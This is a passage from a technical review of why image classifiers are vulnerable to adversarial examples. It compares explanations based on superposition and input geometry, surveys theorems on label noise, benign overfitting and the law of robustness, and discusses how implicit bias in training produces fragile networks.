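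Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying only the last layer of image transformers, where the direction of each class is known. On CIFAR-10, they used the overlaps between these directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With two units before the last layer, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89. With ten, one for each class, it was 0.16. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because few directions are available to an attack in a two-unit layer.

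Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This may be relevant to ordinary networks, whose layers are often much wider than the number of classes but may use only a few of their dimensions.

But reducing interference in the last layer did not protect these classifiers. Shi and colleagues report that the classifiers' robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the narrow layer widened. Interference in the last layer may determine which other classes an attack disturbs without causing the attack to succeed. Earlier layers could still contain harmful superposition.

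### How to tell the explanations apart

Adversarial examples can arise without superposition. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier adds 10,000 weak features into a single score, and an attacker can reverse nearly all of its answers. Nobody could recover the separate features from that score, so the classifier doesn't store them in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. The number of input dimensions can't be the whole explanation either, because adversarial training makes networks more robust without changing that number.

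The two families explain different observations:

| Observation | Geometry | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted changes succeed where random noise fails | Explained | Explained |
| Networks with random weights are sensitive | Explained | Not needed, since these networks have learned no features |
| Attacks are harder to see at higher resolution | Consistent, though the cause is open | No clear prediction |
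| Adversarial examples transfer between networks | Not explained by dimension alone | Explained if networks arrange features alike |
| Networks learn real classes from fixed-target images | Not explained | Possible if attacks activate useful features |
| Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy | Not explained by dimension alone | Explained if the network has to give up features |
| Robust training sometimes increases the number of features | No prediction | Conflicts with the simple version |

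A decisive experiment would vary the overlap between features throughout an image classifier while keeping the photographs, the resolution and the ordinary accuracy the same. Without training on attacked images, robust accuracy should rise steeply as the overlap falls if superposition is the main cause, and hardly change if the main cause is the geometry of the input space. The experiments on image transformers with wider layers have come closest so far, but they changed the overlap only at the end of the network. Nobody can yet control it in every layer of a real classifier.

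Salvatore and colleagues' explanation needs a similar test, since none of their 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional class regions. Researchers could train a network to narrow these regions without showing it any attacked images, measure them with samples that do not start from random noise, and then run AutoAttack. If the regions shrank but robust accuracy stayed near zero, low dimension would be a by-product of robust training rather than the reason it works.

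## Do the two puzzles have a common cause?

Geometry and superposition may explain why small changes alter a network's answer, but neither has much to do with fitting random labels. Other researchers have proposed three links between the two findings. A network that memorises wrong labels may give wrong answers for inputs close to ordinary images. A network may have too few parameters to fit noisy labels with a smooth function, or training may favour solutions that predict well on new data but are easy to fool. Theorems support all three ideas in particular settings, but none of them accounts for most of the sensitivity of ordinary image classifiers.

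### Why wrong labels could help an attacker

We can picture all the images of one class as a field one kilometre square, with 100 wells scattered over it, each with a radius of one metre. The wells are small regions around mislabelled training images where the network gives the wrong answer. They cover 0.03% of the field, so someone who lands at a random spot almost never falls in. But more than half of the field lies within 50 metres of a well, so anyone who can push people that far can push most of them in. Test error depends on how often a new image lands in a well, while adversarial error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, depends on how often a well is within reach.

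Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this idea into a theorem. In a simple case, the data fall into K equally common clusters, each with radius ρ and a single class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If there are at least

(K/η) ln(K/δ)

training examples, then with probability 1 − δ every cluster contains a mislabelled one. No two points in a cluster are more than 2ρ apart. Any classifier that fits all the training labels therefore has an adversarial error of 100% at a budget of 2ρ. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, 76,000 examples are enough. Test error can still be zero, because the classifier has to be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves.

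Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task built from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made each example by copying one of the images and adding random noise to every pixel, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were so alike that the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and test error and adversarial error both stayed low. When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, the network fitted every label. Over a range of label-noise rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training, and attacks succeeded much less often before then. Adding wrong labels to the full MNIST dataset also raised adversarial error much faster than test error.

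However, the wells of wrong answers in this experiment must extend far beyond the mislabelled images that caused them. With a pixel-noise variance of 1, two copies of the same digit are typically about 40 apart in the L2 norm. The attack could move an image by at most 7, so it could not bring an image close to a mislabelled training image.

### A more general theorem and its limits

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumption that the data form clusters. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. With at least

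(8N/(μη)) ln(2N/δ)

training examples, any classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at a budget of ρ.

The difficulty is that N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers roughly estimate that the theorem would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ images to explain the effect on MNIST at a budget of 0.2, but the effect appears with 50,000. A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions. For data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier that fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and is still robust at almost every point. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples.

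A model can fit noise without becoming fragile, so the harm must come from the way networks fit it. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a horizontal line in a plane. A classifier could fit a mislabelled point by changing its answer only in a tiny interval around it. Suppose instead that the region with the wrong answer is shaped like a T, with a thin stem that crosses the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. The classifier still gets the other points under the bar right, but a small push upwards moves them into the bar, where its answer is wrong. New data always fall on the line, so test error hardly rises. Paleka and Sanyal offer the T as an illustration, not an exact description of what networks do.

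Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which the choice of model determines whether the classifier is robust. The inputs lie close to whole numbers, and the class depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number contain an odd number of ones. A model that can express only rules of this kind can't fit the wrong labels in the training data, so it learns the true rule and is robust. A model that can label any set of intervals fits every label and can still have zero test error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%.

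### Fitting noise makes the weights longer

Fitting noise can also make linear regression fragile, though not by creating separate regions with wrong answers. An attacker who can change the input by a vector of length α can shift the prediction by α times the length of the weight vector. In benign overfitting, the noise is spread over many directions in which the inputs vary little, which keeps test error low but does not keep the weight vector short.

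Suppose there are 100 training examples, one strong direction with variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.00001. The true rule uses only the strong direction, with a weight of 1, and the label noise has variance 1. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 1. To fit an error e in one label, the minimum-norm solution adds about e times that input's weak part to the weight vector, so 100 such errors add about 100 to the vector's squared length. The noise adds only about 0.011 to the error on new inputs, but it makes the weight vector about ten times as long as the true one. Changing an input by a length of 0.1 can therefore shift the prediction by about 1, but can shift the true rule's answer by at most 0.1.

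Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that this pattern is general. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, and unless the label noise is very small, the error on new inputs approaches the best possible as the training set grows, while the error under attack grows without limit. This happens at any fixed attack budget, even though the true rule is robust. In this setting, fitting noise causes the fragility. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weights onto the space that the training inputs span, so it can't be longer than the true weights, and the model stays robust.

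A penalty on large weights can help. In the example above, a moderate penalty shortens the weight vector from 10 to about 1.3 and raises the error on new inputs only from 0.011 to 0.018. But Hao and Zhang also describe kinds of data for which any penalty strong enough to limit the error under attack makes the ordinary error many times higher than it is with no penalty.

The result also extends to extremely wide two-layer networks whose output is almost linear in their weights. The extension requires inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples, so it does not cover CIFAR-10.

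### How much harm do real labelling mistakes do?

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks fitted these labels, but adversarially trained ones did not. The researchers then gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one got 997 images wrong, 994 of which had random labels. Noisy examples are therefore the first that adversarial training fails to fit, though the adversarially trained network still fitted about 89% of the random labels.

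In tests on CIFAR-10 by Sanyal and colleagues, a larger budget during adversarial training left more of the unaltered images misclassified:

| L2 budget during training | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 18.4% |

Many of the images that robust networks failed to fit were correctly labelled but unusual. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of very similar training and test images that an ordinary network classified correctly and a robust one got wrong. Adversarial training may therefore reduce accuracy partly because robust networks fail to memorise rare examples.

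Labelling mistakes made by people appear to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each image's label was the majority choice of three people, and about 9% of the labels were wrong. A network that fitted all of these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. A network trained with the same number of random mistakes was easier to fool.

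A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few correctly labelled neighbours, while random mistakes also fall among typical images. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random mistakes are nearly as harmful as mistakes placed by an attacker, if the training set is somewhat larger and the budget is twice as big.

The experiment with human labels is strong evidence that wrong labels are not the main problem on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the original labels already have a robust accuracy of about zero at the usual budget, and adding many more human labelling mistakes made little difference. Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

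They also improved robustness without correcting any labels. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into broader groups. They trained one network on the classes and another on only the groups, then added up the first network's scores within each group. The first network had lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget. More detailed labels may lead a network to learn better features.

### The law of robustness

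A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that small changes to an input have small effects on the output. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs a large number of parameters to fit noisy labels and keep this constant small. For n training examples with d dimensions and a model with p parameters, its Lipschitz constant L must satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

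L ≥ (τ/σ) √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and τ is how far the model's mean squared error on the training data falls below σ². A model with about n parameters can usually fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly requires about nd parameters.

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses of +1 and −1 and the model has to match them exactly.

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that such a function is nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that its output differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant.
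2. The average can't be close to both +1 and −1. For at least one of these labels, the function therefore gives the right output with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the examples have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent.
3. With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²), by the same addition of probabilities as in the finite-class bound. For a model with p parameters, ln N is about p, apart from a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the same as L ≥ √(nd/p).

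The result is close to the best possible. If the training inputs are far apart, as random points in high dimensions are, a function can place a smooth bump of the right height around each one. This function needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the positions and labels, and its Lipschitz constant stays moderate however many examples there are.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This makes √(nd/p) 9.7 for the small Inception network, which has 1.65 million parameters, and 1.4 for the network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. This fits the observation that robust networks have to be large.

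But these figures leave out the constants. Bubeck and Sellke state them explicitly in the version of the theorem for a finite class of functions, and including these constants reduces the bound by a factor of about 100. With 32 bits per parameter and c = 1, the theorem then guarantees only that the small Inception network's Lipschitz constant is at least 0.02, even if the noise is as large as possible, and that bound is too low to rule anything out. The law describes how the required size grows, but it can't determine whether a particular network is large enough.

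### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the parameters have limited size and the labels contain noise. Without noise, a smooth function could fit the data perfectly. The theorem also applies only to models that fit part of the noise, so it does not apply if training stops early enough.

Isoperimetry is the most doubtful assumption. It holds for normal distributions, spheres and some curved surfaces, but nobody has shown that it holds for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law remains true if d is the data's effective number of dimensions. In what they call a highly speculative comparison, they estimate that a robust network needs 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 billion to 100 billion for ImageNet. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached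 about 95% at 3 million.

The choice of dimension can reverse the conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural CIFAR-10 images have about 20 dimensions. With d = 20, nd is only 1 million, and the small Inception network has more parameters than that. Yet networks of its size are easy to fool after ordinary training.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption altogether. For any distribution of inputs in a bounded space, they get

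L ≥ τ√(n/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The factor of √d has gone, so a number of parameters similar to the number of examples may be enough. For the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, √(n/p) is only 0.17. They point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, far fewer than 154 million.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, for models of any size, L is at least of order τn^(1/d). With enough data, noisy examples lie so close together that no smooth function can fit them. For CIFAR-10, however, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

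All of these laws concern fitting the training data, whereas robust accuracy concerns new images under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has a mean squared training error of s². An attack that moves an input by at most ρ can change the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (s + Lρ)². On new data, the error can't be less than σ², even without an attack. The gap between the two is therefore at least

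σ² − (s + Lρ)²

If the function fits every label, with σ² = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03. A smooth function that fits noise can therefore look much more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

From this, More and colleagues recover a bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant. For functions whose error under attack is small, they derive a second bound that also depends on ρ. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, so bringing in network size requires an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. The second bound is informative only when n^(−1/d) is small, but for CIFAR-10 this quantity is 0.996. The paper contains no experiments.

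### Does training prefer fragile solutions?

The law of robustness gives a minimum number of parameters that a network needs to be robust, but a network with enough parameters may still be fragile. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that training can produce a fragile network even when the data contain no wrong labels and a robust network exists.

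The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in directions almost perpendicular to one another. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class, the centres are 100 from the origin and about 141 from one another, so the classes are well separated.

A robust network can use one hidden unit for each cluster. The unit for the centre c computes

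max(4c·x/d − 2, 0)

which is 2 at its own centre and 0 at all the others. The output adds the units of one class and subtracts those of the other. Moving an input slightly towards another cluster has no effect, because that cluster's unit stays at zero until the input has gone about half of the way. Even reducing the output to zero takes a change of length 50.

A linear classifier can also solve this task. Its weights are the sum of all the centres, each with a plus or minus sign for its class, divided by d. The score at each centre is +1 or −1, so the classifier labels new examples correctly. An attacker can move an input from the positive class away from the 50 positive centres and towards the 50 negative ones, by 1% of each centre. Each movement changes the score by only 0.01, but together they reduce it from 1 to 0. Because the movements are perpendicular, the combined movement has a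 length of only 10. A slightly larger change reverses the classification.

Frei and colleagues show that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network leads to something like the linear classifier. They study gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on a standard classification loss. Earlier researchers had proved that, once such a network fits its training data, its weights settle into a direction that meets the conditions a network would satisfy if it classified every example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Frei and colleagues prove that every network that meets these conditions predicts well on new data if the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, which is about 8,500 for the 100 clusters above. But if both classes have a fair share of the clusters, a change to the input of order √(d/k) reverses almost every answer.

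The same change works on every input of a class and on every network that training could reach, much as adversarial examples transfer between real networks. The network's width makes no difference, so adding parameters doesn't help.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had proved a similar result for individual training examples that are almost perpendicular. Their proof applies only when the number of examples is roughly the number of dimensions or fewer, but in their experiments the same small change still reversed almost all the answers with much larger training sets.

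These are the clearest cases of an implicit bias that helps prediction and harms robustness. However, their settings are very different from classifying photographs. The networks have only two layers, and the assumptions about the clusters imply that a linear classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly.

### A different architecture can reverse the bias

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied clustered data of the same kind and changed only the hidden units. Each unit's usual ReLU output is multiplied by a power of the cosine between the input and the unit's weights:

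max(w·x, 0) × cos(x, w)^(p−1), for inputs of length 1

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. A higher p reduces the response of units that point in a different direction from the input. For example, a unit that points towards the average of 50 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them, so raising p from 1 to 3 cuts its response to each centre to a fiftieth. A higher p therefore increases the advantage of pointing at a single cluster.

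With 100 clusters whose centres have length 1, a network that has learned only the average direction of each class can be fooled by a change of just over 0.1. A network that has learned the separate clusters resists changes of up to about 0.7. Min and Vidal prove this for the two finished classifiers, but they only conjecture that training finds the first with p = 1 and the second with p of at least 3. They support the conjecture with a partial analysis and experiments. Shallow networks with the new units were also more robust on real datasets.

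The training method also matters during adversarial training. An L∞ attack of size ε can reduce a linear classifier's margin by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent keeps the sum of the squared weights small, while coordinate descent keeps the sum of the absolute values small. In a test with normally distributed data, the two methods had similar generalisation gaps without an attack, but coordinate descent had a smaller gap under one.

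Rewriting each weight as a difference of two squares gave gradient descent the same advantage, although the model could still express only linear functions. The best choice depends on the data, and keeping the sum of the squared weights small works better when the true rule uses many features but each input contains only a few. In experiments with deep networks, Tsilivis and colleagues found that the choice of training method affected robustness more as the allowed input changes grew larger.

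### Either problem can occur alone

Fitting noise is probably not the main reason that networks are easy to fool, because one problem often occurs without the other.

| Model | Fits wrong labels | Easy to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for MNIST | Not in general, because its capacity is too low | Yes |
| Network with random weights | No | Yes |
| Two-layer ReLU network on clean clusters | There are none | Yes |
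| Minimum-norm regression on noisy labels | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum-norm regression without noise | There are none | No, if the true rule is robust |
| Function with a bump around each training input | Yes | No, if the inputs are far apart |

Wrong labels can cause sensitivity, as in Nakkiran's task with black and white images. But on CIFAR-10, standard attacks mostly exploit patterns that help classify new images, and a network would learn these even from perfectly labelled data.

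The outputs of easily fooled models all depend strongly on changes that ordinary data rarely contain, so test error hardly reflects this dependence. Its cause differs between models. Minimum-norm regression stores noise in weak directions, the network trained on clusters adds up small amounts of evidence from all the clusters, and a random network has not been trained to ignore any changes. Correcting labels, adding parameters or changing the hidden units can each remove at most one of these causes. Adversarial training penalises harmful dependence whatever its cause, which may be why it has worked better on photographs than any of these remedies alone.
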